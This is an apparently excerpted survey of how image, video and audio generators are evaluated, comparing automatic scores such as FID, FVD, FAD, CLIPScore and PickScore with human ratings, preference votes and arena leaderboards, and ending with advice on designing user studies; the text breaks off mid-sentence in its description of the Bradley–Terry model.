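The question "Which set is more diverse?" is ambiguous. One set might show the same kind of flower in eight colours, and another eight kinds of flower that are all red. In *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025) tested whether naming the attribute helps. They controlled what varied in the sets they generated, such as the colour or the kind of flower, and compared people's answers with the intended ones.

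When the question named no attribute, people gave the intended answer only 30.0% of the time for sets of four images and 26.7% for sets of eight, no better than guessing. Naming the attribute raised this to 82.5% and 53.3%. Asking people first to count the different values in each set, such as the number of colours, raised accuracy for sets of eight to 77.9%. Answers to the question that named no attribute are hard to interpret, because people may have seen diversity but missed the intended answer, which depended on an attribute they had not been told about.

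The main study used the counting method with sets of eight images from five text-to-image models of 2023 and 2024. It covered 86 combinations, such as the colour of an apple or the species of a tree. Including pilot tests, 20 raters gave 24,591 answers, and each answer took about 32 seconds with the final version. Krippendorff's alpha was above 0.8 for every pair of models, far higher than the 0.301 that Nierula and colleagues found for realism. People agree well on how many colours they see, but this doesn't show that they would care about colour if they weren't asked about it.

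Albuquerque and colleagues then checked how often the Vendi score agreed with the raters on which set was more diverse, leaving out pairs that the raters had called equally diverse. It agreed about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the two counts differed by more than four (for example, two colours against seven), as in about 24% of the data, agreement rose to about 80%. The score was also poor at identifying sets that people considered equally diverse. The researchers report better results for whole models, where Vendi rankings averaged over many prompts did not reverse any conclusion from the human ratings.

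One reason for the modest agreement is that the Vendi score responds to every difference between images, while the raters considered only one. The researchers tried to restrict the score to that one by using networks that take a question as well as an image, but this had no consistent effect. Asking about the colour of the apple worked no better than asking where the Eiffel Tower is, so the features apparently came almost entirely from the image. *T-DIG* (2026) also focuses the Vendi score on a named aspect, such as lighting or pose, by computing it from TPIPS, a similarity measure trained on human judgements about that aspect.

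A model can also do the counting. Albuquerque and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model that can read images, the same task as their raters, and it did better than they did on the controlled sets. But the answer key for those sets came from the prompts, not from the finished pictures. In a set of chairs meant to show eight materials, every rater counted only three or four, because several of the chairs looked alike. In such cases, the raters' counts may be a more accurate measure of the visible variety than the answer key, even though they were treated as errors.

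## Text-to-image models: scores against human ratings and preferences

Most of the generators compared so far imitate a fixed collection of photographs and are scored against it. A text-to-image model has no such collection to match, because it generates whatever the user describes, which is often something nobody could photograph.

FID needs real images for comparison, which researchers usually take from COCO. They have the model generate an image for each of thousands of COCO captions, then compare the results with the COCO photographs. In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) object that these captions describe everyday snapshots, while people mainly use image generators to create fictional scenes. For example, one COCO caption reads "The pantry door of the small kitchen is closed", while one of their users asked for "A panda bear as a mad scientist".

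FID also ignores the prompt. Shuffling the generated pictures so that every caption got the wrong one would not change the score. Researchers therefore often report CLIPScore as well, which measures how similar CLIP's features for the caption are to its features for the picture. CMMD has both of FID's problems, since it compares the pictures with the same photographs and ignores the captions.

### How papers asked people before 2023

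*Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Otani, Togashi et al., 2023) surveyed 37 papers on text-to-image models, nearly all from 2017 to 2022. Seventeen used only automatic scores. The other 20 included human ratings, but few gave enough detail for anyone to repeat the experiment. Of those 20, 18 reported the number of images, 11 the number of raters, and only four the number of ratings per image. None reported how well the raters agreed, so readers could not tell whether the ratings were much better than noise.

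People chose the best of several images in ten papers, ranked images in nine, and used a numerical scale in three. They judged overall quality in 18 papers and fit to the prompt in 14, so some papers covered only one of the two.

Otani and colleagues proposed a standard task in which a rater sees one image with its prompt and rates it from 1 to 5 on alignment (how well it matches the description) and fidelity (whether it looks like a real photograph or AI-generated). They preferred ratings to comparisons because an image can win a comparison just because the other image is poor, and the images used for comparison soon go out of date. But ratings are harder to give and therefore noisier.

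The wording of the questions and labels made a large difference to how much raters agreed. A pilot with 100 COCO photographs and 100 Stable Diffusion images first used general questions and the usual labels for a five-point scale. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between raters, was only 0.18 for fidelity and 0.07 for alignment. More specific questions and labels raised it to 0.39 and 0.26.

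The choice of raters also affected agreement and scores. When the researchers required only that Mechanical Turk workers be adults with a good record of approved work, agreement on fidelity was low (alpha = 0.11). These workers gave Stable Diffusion an average of 3.81, about one point below the photographs' 4.78. Workers with the site's "Master" status agreed much better (0.53) and gave Stable Diffusion 2.65 and the photographs 4.58, a gap of almost two points. Careless raters therefore add noise and also make a generator look closer to reality than it is.

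### CogView2 first, Stable Diffusion second

For the main study, 148 Masters rated 1,000 COCO photographs and 1,000 images from each of four generators: two diffusion models (Stable Diffusion and GLIDE), a GAN (LAFITE) and a transformer (CogView2). Each image received three ratings. The 15,000 ratings took 30 hours to collect and cost $750 in pay. Alpha was 0.41 for fidelity and 0.48 for alignment.

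| Images | Fidelity (1–5) | Alignment (1–5) | FID | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 4.49 | 4.78 | – | 0.76 |
| Stable Diffusion | 3.09 | 4.35 | 32.19 | 0.78 |
| GLIDE | 2.56 | 2.96 | 39.80 | 0.68 |
| CogView2 | 2.19 | 3.55 | 29.57 | 0.68 |
| LAFITE | 1.77 | 3.73 | 34.46 | 0.82 |

FID ranks CogView2 first, but people rated it third for fidelity to real images, after Stable Diffusion in first place and GLIDE, which has the worst FID, in second. Otani and colleagues also saw more flaws in CogView2's pictures. FID's rank correlation with human ratings is 0 for fidelity and 0.4 for alignment with the caption. The correlation may be higher for alignment because a picture that leaves out much of what the caption mentions also differs in content from the photograph.

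With only four models, the evidence again lies in the individual reversals. The human rankings are reliable, because the fidelity ratings of every pair of models differed significantly. The FIDs are less reliable. They were probably computed from the same 1,000 images per model, since Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 32.19, more than twice the 14.6 that version 1.5 scored against 30,000 COCO photographs. With so few images, CogView2's lead of 2.6 points over Stable Diffusion could be due to chance. Chance is less likely to explain why GLIDE's FID is 10 points worse than CogView2's.

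CLIPScore also disagreed with human ratings. It scored both LAFITE and Stable Diffusion above real photographs with their own captions, although people rated the photographs highest for alignment. LAFITE's training objective included CLIP, so its score probably overstates how well its images match the text.

Otani and colleagues repeated the ratings with two collections of more varied and difficult prompts, DrawBench and PartiPrompts. The fidelity ranking stayed the same, but on DrawBench alpha fell to 0.13 for fidelity and 0.19 for alignment. They couldn't compute FID for these prompts, which come without reference photographs.

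### Preference and guidance in Pick-a-Pic

Kirstain and colleagues tested FID against people's preferences instead of ratings of realism. They generated images for 100 COCO captions with three models (Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0), each at guidance settings of 3, 6 and 9. The raters, who were friends and colleagues of the researchers, ranked the nine images for each caption. The researchers then calculated how often each of the nine combinations of model and guidance setting beat the others, once according to the raters and once according to FID. The correlation between the two was −0.90, where +1 would be perfect agreement, so the combinations with the best FIDs were mostly the ones people liked least.

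The researchers suspect that guidance is the reason. Strong guidance usually gives more vivid pictures, which people tend to like but which look less like COCO photographs. In that case, the result says little about how well FID compares different models. Suppose people rank all three models at guidance 9 first, then the three at 6, then the three at 3. Suppose also that FID reverses the order of the guidance settings but agrees with people about the order of the models within each. Six of the nine versions are then six places out of position, and the other three are in the right place:

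$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times (6 \times 6^2)}{9 \times (9^2 - 1)} = 1 - \frac{1296}{720} = -0.8.$$

FID could therefore order the models perfectly at every guidance setting and still have a correlation of −0.8 with people.

As with DiT, some of FID's penalty for strong guidance may be justified, because raters who see only one image per caption from each version cannot notice a loss of variety.

### SDXL

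Guidance is less likely to explain the poor FID of SDXL, a larger successor to Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1. In *SDXL*, Podell, English and colleagues (2023) asked people to pick their favourite among images from four systems. SDXL with an extra model that refines details won 48.4% of the choices, and SDXL alone won 36.9%. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 won 7.9% and 6.7%. Yet SDXL had the worst FID of the three models, based on 10,000 COCO captions. They plotted FID over a range of guidance settings, so one badly chosen setting can't be the reason.

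Podell and colleagues concluded that FID is unsuitable for judging text-to-image models, but they still used it on ImageNet to compare three ways of handling small training images. They justified this by noting that Inception-v3 was trained on ImageNet. That is a weak reason, since FID had no useful relation to human error rates on ImageNet in Stein and colleagues' study. A better reason is that the three versions were otherwise very similar, and FID is more dependable for such comparisons.

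### Realism and beauty rated separately

FID matched human ratings better when people rated realism for a large number of models. *Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (HEIM; Lee, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2023) compared 26 models. At least five people rated each image, answering a question about realism much like Otani and colleagues'. COCO photographs averaged 4.48 out of 5, almost the same as in the earlier study, and no model scored above 3.

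Of the three automatic scores that Lee and colleagues reported, FID agreed best with people. Its correlation with rated realism was 0.59, presumably with the sign flipped so that positive values mean agreement. The correlation was 0.42 between CLIPScore and rated alignment, and 0.39 between an automatic aesthetics predictor and rated aesthetics. Lee and colleagues call the overall correlation between automatic scores and human ratings weak. With 26 models, a 95% interval for FID's correlation runs from about 0.26 to 0.80, so the relation is unlikely to be due to chance. The interval is probably too narrow, though, because more than half of the models are versions of Stable Diffusion.

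HEIM also shows why realism and preference can give different rankings. It reports a win rate for each model, which is the share of the other models that it beats:

| Model | Win rate, realism | Win rate, aesthetics |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | 100% | 84% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 88% | 67% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 with Promptist | 4% | 88% |
| Openjourney (first version) | 8% | 84% |

Openjourney is a version of Stable Diffusion with further training on art. Promptist rewrites the user's prompt to get more attractive pictures and leaves the generator unchanged. Adding it to Stable Diffusion 1.4 moved that model from near the top for realism to near the bottom, but made it the best of all 26 for aesthetics. Lee and colleagues describe a trade-off between the two qualities, though DALL-E 2 did well on both. Across all the models, the correlation between the two win rates is about −0.1, so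 even a perfect measure of realism would have been almost no help in predicting which of them made the most attractive pictures.

### Models that predict votes

If the aim is to predict what people like, one can train a model on their choices. Kirstain and colleagues built a web app in which users type a prompt, see two images, and pick one or declare a tie. A new image then replaces the rejected one. They used 583,747 of these votes to train PickScore, which starts from a version of CLIP. For a prompt $x$ and an image $y$, the score is

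$$s(x,y) = T\,E_{\text{txt}}(x)\cdot E_{\text{img}}(y),$$

where $E_{\text{txt}}$ and $E_{\text{img}}$ are the features of the text and the image, and $T$ is a learned constant. The predicted chance that a user picks $y_1$ over $y_2$ is

$$\hat{p}_1 = \frac{e^{s(x,y_1)}}{e^{s(x,y_1)} + e^{s(x,y_2)}}.$$

An image that scores one point higher than its rival should win about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the features to make these probabilities match the votes as closely as possible, with a target of 50% for ties.

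PickScore predicted 70.5% of new votes correctly, with half credit when only the vote or the prediction was a tie. Random guesses got 56.8% and people got 68.0%, so the paper calls PickScore's performance superhuman. But these people, again friends and colleagues, were guessing a stranger's choice without knowing what that user had in mind, as Kirstain et al. point out.

In the test with nine versions on COCO captions, PickScore correlated at 0.92 with the raters' judgements. Across 45 versions on users' own prompts, its correlation with the users' ranking was 0.79, compared with 0.49 for ImageReward and 0.31 for CLIP without PickScore's training. The second comparison gives PickScore an advantage because the votes came from the app that supplied its training data, while ImageReward was trained on judgements from paid workers who followed set criteria. PickScore also sometimes gave a higher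 score to a more attractive image that fitted the prompt less well.

Researchers still use these votes. *FestDPO* (2026), which tunes fast generators to match human preferences, uses a later version of Pick-a-Pic, with 851,293 pairs, and HPSv2, a collection of about 798,000 choices. The Pick-a-Pic images come from Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 and early versions of SDXL. Preference models trained on these images reflect the faults people disliked in the generators of 2022 and 2023, and current generators may have different faults.

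### Public voting sites in 2025 and 2026

The most prominent rankings of commercial image models now come from public votes. *Image Generators in the Arena* describes how Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs such votes. Its site picks two models at random, gives both the same prompt, and asks a visitor to choose between the results. It then turns the votes into Elo ratings, which come from chess.

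Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* lists 165 entries, with models up to September 2026. GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst (1,195) and GPT Image 2.5 Flare (1,189) lead, and they are practically tied because each rating has a margin of 9 points. SDXL (677), Stable Diffusion 2.1 (548) and Stable Diffusion 1.5 (455) are near the bottom. On the usual Elo scale, SDXL would win about 68% of its votes against version 2.1 and 78% against version 1.5. These ratings, based on more than 10,000 votes for each model, support the developers' own user study and contradict the FIDs.

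The other large site, LMArena, had 3.8 million votes on 37 models in December 2025 (*Text-to-Image Arena*, 2025). Now called Arena, it was ranking 88 models on art prompts by late November 2026, using 953,510 votes (Arena, 2026). Seven of the top 15 models in that ranking also appear at Artificial Analysis, and both sites rank them in the same order except for one neighbouring pair, Grok Imagine Image 2.0 and MAI-Image-2.6. But Muse Image, which is just outside Arena's top 15, ranks above two of those seven at Artificial Analysis. Still, the two sites' rankings are much the same at the top, even though the votes come from different visitors and different prompts.

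Developers publicize these ranks. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) reports a gain of 79 points over the previous model. But ratings are meaningful only relative to other models on the same site at the same time. Artificial Analysis rated GPT Image 2 at 1,339 earlier in 2026 and 1,171 on the later list, apparently because the site had changed its scale. Ranks also depend on the type of prompt. Seedream 5.5 was ninth for art at Arena but 11th overall, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by a Chinese technology site. The summary includes a warning that the votes reflect subjective preference and are not a test of absolute ability.

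Neither site lists FID. Cost may be one reason. FID usually takes 50,000 images, which would cost about $10,500 for the leading model at the price Artificial Analysis lists, $210.70 per 1,000. The score remains common in research on generators with a fixed dataset, such as the ImageNet models that Xu and colleagues compared in 2026. For text-to-image models, *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) notes that evaluations still often rely on automatic scores, although FID can differ from users' judgements. Nobody seems to have counted how many recent papers report FID.

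### What a vote leaves out

A preference vote doesn't show whether people chose an image for its beauty, its fit to the prompt or its realism. Adding photographs to the comparison doesn't solve this, because even a clear win for the generated images would show only that people liked them better, not that they mistook them for photographs. *Best AI Image Models 2026* (Rebules, 2026) reports a test in which 13 professionals ranked GPT Image 2 above photographs overall, though it had no statistically clear advantage in direct comparisons with them. The test was small, and the company behind it sells image tools.

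Galatolo, Cimino and Cogotti (2022) tested realism separately in *TeTIm-Eval* by showing 183 people a caption with one real and one generated picture and asking which was real. People were right 68% of the time overall, 77% for photographs of people and 60% for traditional drawings. The researchers left FID out because their 300 captions were too few to give a reliable value.

Votes also miss diversity, because a visitor sees only one image from each model. They can even reward a model for having less of it. Suppose 60% of voters prefer watercolours of a fox and 40% prefer ink drawings. One model produces each style half the time, and another produces only watercolours, equally well. When both show a watercolour, each wins half the votes. When the first shows an ink drawing, the second wins 60%. The second model therefore wins

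$$0.5 \times 50\% + 0.5 \times 60\% = 55\%$$

of all votes, although two voters in five would rather have had an ink drawing. Anything else that shows up only across many images goes unnoticed in the same way. In HEIM, DALL-E 2 came first for realism but beat only 10% of the other models on gender bias.

One way to handle differences in taste is to predict each person's choices separately. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) does this for the 631 Pick-a-Pic users with the most votes and tests the predictions on 50 further choices from each. This could give the minority who prefer ink drawings the pictures they want, if the generator can still make them.

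## The same kind of score for video and sound

The method behind FID needs only a pretrained network and a set of real examples, so researchers soon applied it to other media. The Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) and the Fréchet Audio Distance (FAD), both from 2018, use the same formula, FVD with features from a video network and FAD with features from an audio network. Neither network was trained to judge quality, so both scores could fail in the same way as FID.

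### From clips to features

FVD uses a network called I3D. *Beyond FVD* (Luo, Favero and colleagues, 2024) explains that I3D was adapted from Inception-v1, the first Inception image classifier. Its designers copied each filter along the time axis, so a filter that had covered a patch of one picture now covers that patch in several successive frames. They then trained the network on Kinetics-400, a collection of videos of 400 human actions. FVD uses the network's 400 class scores as its features, whereas FID uses the layer before the class scores. FVD therefore describes even a video of drifting clouds by how strongly it resembles each of the 400 human actions.

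*Fréchet Audio Distance* (Kilgour, Zuluaga and colleagues, 2018) proposed FAD for checking software that cleans up music recordings. The score later became the default for generated sound. It usually relies on VGGish, an audio classifier that turns every 0.96 seconds of sound into 128 features. One clip yields several lists of features, so FAD can be computed for a single song, whereas FID can't be computed for a single image.

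FVD and FAD both started with more human evidence than FID had. Google Research's *Audio and Visual Quality Measurement Using Fréchet Distance* reports 10,000 human comparisons of video pairs and 69,000 of audio pairs. It describes the correlations as high, but FAD's correlation with listeners' judgements was moderate, at 0.52, compared with 0.39 for the signal-to-distortion ratio, a standard measure of audio damage. For FVD, *Towards Accurate Generative Models of Video* (2018) selected video generators that were indistinguishable on one score and tested whether they differed in people's judgements or on other scores. FVD did better than every other score tested.

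### Flicker between frames

A video score should get worse when motion is bad, but most ways of spoiling motion also spoil the individual frames. *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance* (Ge, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2024) separated the two effects by making two damaged copies of the same real clips. The first copy had the same blur or warping in every frame. In the second, blur or warping of similar strength was chosen randomly for each frame, so the picture flickered or wobbled. FID, computed on the single frames, differed by about 1% at most between the copies. Any larger difference in FVD must therefore come from the motion.

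The table compares how much the distance rose with I3D and with VideoMAE-v2 when the damage varied from frame to frame. VideoMAE-v2 is a network trained to fill in hidden parts of videos. This version was trained further on clips of simple hand movements, where only the motion distinguishes the classes.

| Real videos | Blur, I3D (FVD) | Blur, VideoMAE-v2 | Warping, I3D (FVD) | Warping, VideoMAE-v2 |
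|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human actions (UCF-101) | +17% | +213% | +73% | +435% |
| Time-lapse skies | +36% | +473% | +123% | +641% |
| Talking faces | +4% | +259% | +51% | +488% |
| Tai chi | +18% | +218% | +82% | +808% |
| Hand movements | +14% | +246% | +57% | +252% |
| Human actions (Kinetics-400) | +16% | +206% | +76% | +351% |

Ge and colleagues conclude that FVD rises only slightly when motion gets much worse. That is fair for blur, but warping raised FVD by at least half. How much the score should rise depends on how bad the flicker looks to people, and the study relied on the researchers' own impressions rather than a panel of raters. In their opening example, wobbling clips got a slightly better FVD (310.52) than steady clips with slightly stronger warping (317.10). They write that most people would find the steady clips closer to the originals. They are probably right, but the table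 shows only that VideoMAE-v2 is more sensitive, not that it better matches viewers' judgements.

The training task seems to explain most of the difference. Ge and colleagues compared two transformers trained on the same Kinetics-400 videos. Varying the blur raised the distance by 0.5% to 10% with the transformer trained to name actions, and by 54% to 221% with the one trained to reconstruct hidden parts. A network can recognise "playing saxophone" by spotting a saxophone, so training it to name actions does little to make it follow the player's movements, much as training a classifier on ImageNet does little to make it encode faces. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* found the same contrast by splitting up the distance for clips with varying damage. Changes in appearance accounted for more of the distance than flicker did in I3D features, but for less of it in VideoMAE-v2 features.

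### Videos in which nothing moves

Ge and colleagues also repeated the experiment in which Kynkäänniemi and colleagues had lowered FID just by selecting images. They generated 16,384 clips with each of several models and froze each clip by repeating its first frame 16 times. They then chose 2,048 of the frozen clips to make FVD as low as possible, which cut the FVD of the frozen clips by 32% to 55%. For skies generated by DIGAN, a video GAN, FVD was 157 for the moving clips, 231 for the frozen ones and 116 for the selected frozen ones, so the selected still clips scored better than the model's moving ones. With VideoMAE-v2 features, selection lowered the distance by only 5% to 13%.

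Some of the same results favour FVD. Before any selection, freezing the clips more than tripled FVD in seven of the ten combinations of model and dataset. In eight of the ten, the proportional rise was larger with I3D than with VideoMAE-v2. FVD is evidently sensitive to a complete lack of movement, but it seems less reliable as a measure of whether movement looks right.

Longer videos from real generators fit this reading. StyleGAN-V, another video GAN, produces skies that move naturally over 128 frames, while a variant with a different motion component repeats the same patterns. The variant nevertheless gets the better FVD, at 173 against 191 (lower is better). Computed with VideoMAE-v2 features, the score is 617 for the variant and 333 for the original, which matches what the researchers saw. *Generating Long Videos of Dynamic Scenes* (2022) had already called FVD "essentially blind to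 unrealistic repetition of content over time". That paper found FVD most useful for comparing slight variants of one architecture, which is also where FID is most dependable, but FVD ranked the two StyleGAN-V models wrongly even though they are such variants.

### Twenty raters and four kinds of damage

Luo and colleagues asked people to judge damaged real clips rather than generated ones. They took 24 clips of human actions from UCF-101 and 24 of skies, and damaged them with medium blur, strong blur, warping, or black and white specks. The strength of the blur varied between frames. Twenty raters compared the kinds of damage in pairs. The researchers turned the votes into one number for how bad each kind looked, then used cosine similarity to compare these four numbers with the four distances from each score.

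On the action clips, people minded the specks least and preferred them to strong blur 95% of the time, but I3D distances react far more to specks than to the other kinds of damage. FVD agreed with the raters 31% of the time for actions and 58% for skies. Luo and colleagues propose JEDi, which combines a kernel distance with V-JEPA, a network trained to predict the features of hidden parts of a video. JEDi's agreement with the raters was 79% for actions and 78% for skies.

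These percentages are less impressive than they look, because cosine similarity tends to be high when all the numbers are positive. I calculated from the published votes that a score giving all four kinds of damage the same distance would match the raters at about 72% for actions and 96% for skies. FVD did much worse, which is real evidence against it. JEDi did only slightly better on actions and worse on skies, so the study is weak evidence that JEDi agrees with people. The sky ratings are also a poor standard, because the raters agreed with each other only 54% of the time.

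As with images, the choice of network mattered more than the choice of distance. On the action clips, agreement with the raters ranged from 79% to 83% across five distances with the basic version of V-JEPA, and from 22% to 51% with I3D. In a separate test, mild blur even improved FVD from 64.7 to 60.4.

### Bagpipes and other blind spots in sound

FAD is sensitive to bagpipes, much as FID is to seat belts and bow ties. In *Adapting Frechet Audio Distance for Generative Music Evaluation*, Gui, Gamper and colleagues (2023) computed a separate FAD for each recording in MusicCaps, a collection of ten-second music clips that many papers use as the real examples. With VGGish features, four of the five worst-scoring recordings were bagpipe music. Another audio classifier also recognised bagpipes better than any of the other 526 classes in AudioSet, the collection behind VGGish's training task. Gui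 and colleagues suggest that such recognisable sounds produce unusual features, which FAD counts as a large distance.

They also ran a listening test in which ten people rated 300 ten-second excerpts from 1 to 5 for acoustic quality (the recording) and musical quality (the composition and performance). Half of the excerpts were real music, and the rest came from three generators. FAD with VGGish features did not correlate well with either rating. The correlation was best with features from two versions of CLAP, a network that learned to match sounds with captions, much as CLIP does with images.

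The researchers plotted these correlations without listing their values, and calculated them separately for each source of music. The test therefore shows how well FAD picks out the better songs from one generator, but gives little evidence of how well it ranks generators. VGGish also produces only about ten lists of 128 features from a ten-second excerpt, so the estimate of the features' covariance is very rough.

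Jeong (2026) mapped such blind spots more systematically in *An Empirical Analysis of Task-Induced Encoder Bias in Fréchet Audio Distance*, by damaging speech and everyday sounds and computing FAD with six networks. The values below are average reactions on a log scale, where 1 is each network's strongest reaction to any change in the study.

| Network | What it learned to do | Noise, muffling and echo | Shuffled or reversed sound |
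|---|---|---|---|
| AudioMAE | fill in hidden parts of a sound | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| EnCodec | compress sound | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| Wav2Vec 2.0 | pick out the true hidden segment among decoys | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| VGGish | name sounds | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| CLAP | match sounds with captions | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Whisper | transcribe speech | 0.15 | 0.50 |

Whisper has to recognise words through background noise, so its features hardly change when noise is added, but transcription depends heavily on the order of sounds. EnCodec shows almost the opposite pattern. VGGish reacted nine times as strongly as Whisper when the pitch rose by one semitone, a change most listeners would accept. Jeong did not run a listening test, so the table shows which changes each network reacts to but not which network agrees best with people.

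### Seven music generators

*Aligning Text-to-Music Evaluation with Human Preferences* (Huang, Novack and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of how well FAD ranks generators. Mechanical Turk workers heard 2,520 pairs of clips from seven music generators. They chose the better clip separately for fidelity and musicality, without seeing the prompt. The researchers combined these choices into one ranking and compared it with the scores using Kendall's coefficient, which is the share of pairs of ranked items in the same order minus the share in the opposite order.

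| Generator | Rank by listeners | FAD, VGGish | FAD, CLAP | MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MusicGen, large | 1 | 5.65 | 3.90 | 2.74 |
| MusicGen, medium | 2 | 5.80 | 3.94 | 3.50 |
| MusicGen, small | 3 | 6.03 | 3.99 | 3.93 |
| MusicLDM | 4 | 5.54 | 3.92 | 4.71 |
| Stable Audio Open | 5 | 5.55 | 3.88 | 1.97 |
| AudioLDM2 | 6 | 5.63 | 3.91 | 5.32 |
| Riffusion | 7 | 7.99 | 4.18 | 5.48 |

Kendall's coefficient between FAD and the listeners' ranking is 0.14 with either VGGish or CLAP. Of the 21 pairs of generators, FAD puts 12 in the same order as the listeners and 9 in the opposite order, barely better than chance. With VGGish, all nine errors place a MusicGen model behind a generator from another family. FAD ranks the three MusicGen models correctly among themselves and puts Riffusion clearly last. FID shows much the same pattern.

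MAD, Huang and colleagues' own score, uses MERT, a network that learned from music without labels. MAD sorts the features of real and generated music into clusters and compares how the two sets are spread across them. Its coefficient is 0.62, which means it orders 17 of the 21 pairs as listeners did, and all four errors come from ranking Stable Audio Open first. Huang and colleagues call this correlation statistically significant, but their p-value of 0.07 is above the usual threshold of 0.05. They chose MAD's design using artificially degraded music before testing it on these preferences, which makes the result more trustworthy than if they had tuned it to the listeners.

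Models that predict ratings directly have not solved the problem either. *From Aesthetics to Human Preferences* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) used the same preferences to test Meta's Audiobox Aesthetics, which was trained on ratings from 158 people. Excluding ties, its best predictions matched people's preferences 62% of the time for musicality and 59% for fidelity, compared with 50% for guessing. It also gave the human-made MusicCaps recordings a lower average enjoyment score than the output of four of the five generators.

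### Kernel distances for sound

The Kernel Audio Distance (KAD) replaces the Fréchet distance with a Gaussian kernel distance, as CMMD does for images. In *KAD*, Chung, Eu and colleagues (2025) set the kernel's width to the median distance between the features of the real clips, so the width adapts to each feature network. They compared KAD and FAD with average human ratings of nine generators of Foley sounds (everyday sound effects such as footsteps). With the best network for each score, the rank correlation with human ratings was −0.93 for KAD and −0.80 for FAD, where −1 is perfect.

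With nine generators, the rough 95% intervals are −0.70 to −0.99 for KAD and −0.29 to −0.96 for FAD, so the difference could be chance. Networks trained on music did worse on these sound effects, which again suggests that the choice of features matters. Huang and colleagues degraded music in four ways and found no general advantage for kernel distances. Kendall's coefficient with the true order, averaged over several networks, was 0.68 for a kernel distance and 0.72 for the Fréchet distance.

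### Fewer clips and slower tests

KAD has a clearer advantage when there are few clips. Chung and colleagues found that FAD is too high on small samples and that its error roughly halves each time the number of clips doubles, while KAD avoids this bias, as KID does for images. Gui and colleagues instead correct FAD by computing it at several sample sizes and extrapolating to an infinite number of clips.

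Sample size is a bigger problem for video than for images. Studies commonly compute FVD from 2,048 clips, about five for each of I3D's 400 features, whereas FID is usually computed from 50,000 images, about 24 per feature. Luo and colleagues needed 4,350 action clips to bring FVD within 5% of its value at 5,000 clips, but only 700 to do the same for JEDi. Because 4,350 is so close to 5,000, FVD may still have been changing at 5,000 clips. Many datasets contain too few distinct videos, so researchers cut overlapping clips from the same videos, which biases the score.

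Human tests are also slower for sound than for images. The 300 excerpts in Gui and colleagues' study contain 50 minutes of sound, and each participant took about an hour. Stein and colleagues' participants typically judged 200 images in about 15 minutes.

This drawback may help explain why the original scores are still used. *History-Guided Video Diffusion* (2025) uses FVD as its main score, and *AudioGAR* (2026) reports FAD with VGGish, alongside a Fréchet distance from a second audio network. *Align your Latents* (2023) supplemented FVD with a user study because FVD can be unreliable. The study showed people pairs of videos and collected 400 answers for each dataset.

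## Planning a user study that can tell two models apart

Testing with people takes longer than computing automatic scores, but comparing two image models this way need not cost much. Otani and colleagues paid crowd workers five cents per task in their main study. At that rate, 800 judgements would cost $40 plus the recruitment site's fees. Poor design, such as a vague question or too few different images, is more likely to make a study inconclusive than a small budget is.

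### What to ask

Most studies ask one of four questions:

| Question | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Is this image real or fake? | Answers are right or wrong, and 50% errors always means guessing | Stops separating models once people guess |
| Which of these two is more realistic? | Picks up small differences | Doesn't show whether either is realistic |
| Which of these two do you prefer? | Close to what users of a product care about | Mixes realism, beauty and fit to the prompt |
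| How realistic is this, from 1 to 5? | Gives every image its own score | Noisy, and sensitive to wording |

The question put to participants should match the claim being tested. A developer who says that a model's pictures look more like photographs needs to measure realism, not preference. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) count how often people correctly tell real from generated images. They avoid asking whether an image is "photorealistic", partly because participants may give the answer they think the researchers want.

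Ratings need the most preparation. For *KnowVis* (2026), a benchmark for text-to-image models, annotators studied examples and borderline cases and then had to pass a test. Three of them rated each image from 1 to 5 for quality, aesthetics and overall satisfaction, without seeing one another's scores. All three gave the same score 57% of the time, and their highest and lowest scores differed by one point another 30% of the time. Otani and colleagues advise labelling every point on the scale, not just the two ends.

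Researchers who ask raters to compare pairs of images have to decide whether to allow ties. *It Takes Two to Tango* (2025) reviews earlier studies and describes one that let people answer that neither image was significantly better. A tie option spares people from choosing at random, but it lets careless raters avoid comparing the images. Without one, random choices pull the result towards 50%. If raters see no difference in 30% of pairs and choose the better model in 60% of the rest, that model wins 57% of all pairs.

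### One image, a pair or a grid

Comparing every pair of $n$ models, instead of each model with real images, takes $n(n-1)/2$ tests, which is 10 for five models and 66 for twelve. Even if all twelve models were equally good, about three of the 66 tests would show a significant difference at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction, which Stein and colleagues used to compare families of models, controls these false alarms by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests, but each comparison then needs more judgements.

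A grid shows many images at once, and it is the only one of the three displays that can reveal repetition. But one face with a melted ear can be enough to make people reject the whole grid. If a share $q$ of a model's images have an obvious flaw, the chance that a grid of $k$ images contains at least one is

$$1-(1-q)^k.$$

With $q$ at 2% and $k$ at 36, that is already 52%. Suppose raters reject whichever side contains a flaw, and guess when both sides or neither do. Model A then wins the following share of choices against model B, which makes twice as many flawed images:

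| Flawed images, A and B | A's wins with single images | A's wins with grids of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% and 4% | 51% | 63% |
| 10% and 20% | 55% | 51% |

When flaws are rare, showing images in a grid makes the difference between two models easier to detect. When flaws are common, nearly every grid contains one, and the difference almost disappears. Real raters are less strict than a rater who rejects any grid with a flaw, but the result still depends on the size of the grid as well as on the models. Comparisons of realism are easier to interpret when raters see pairs of single images.

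### From choices to a ranking

Pairwise results do not form a ranking by themselves. The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each generator a strength $s$ and assumes that people choose generator $i$ over generator $j$ with probability

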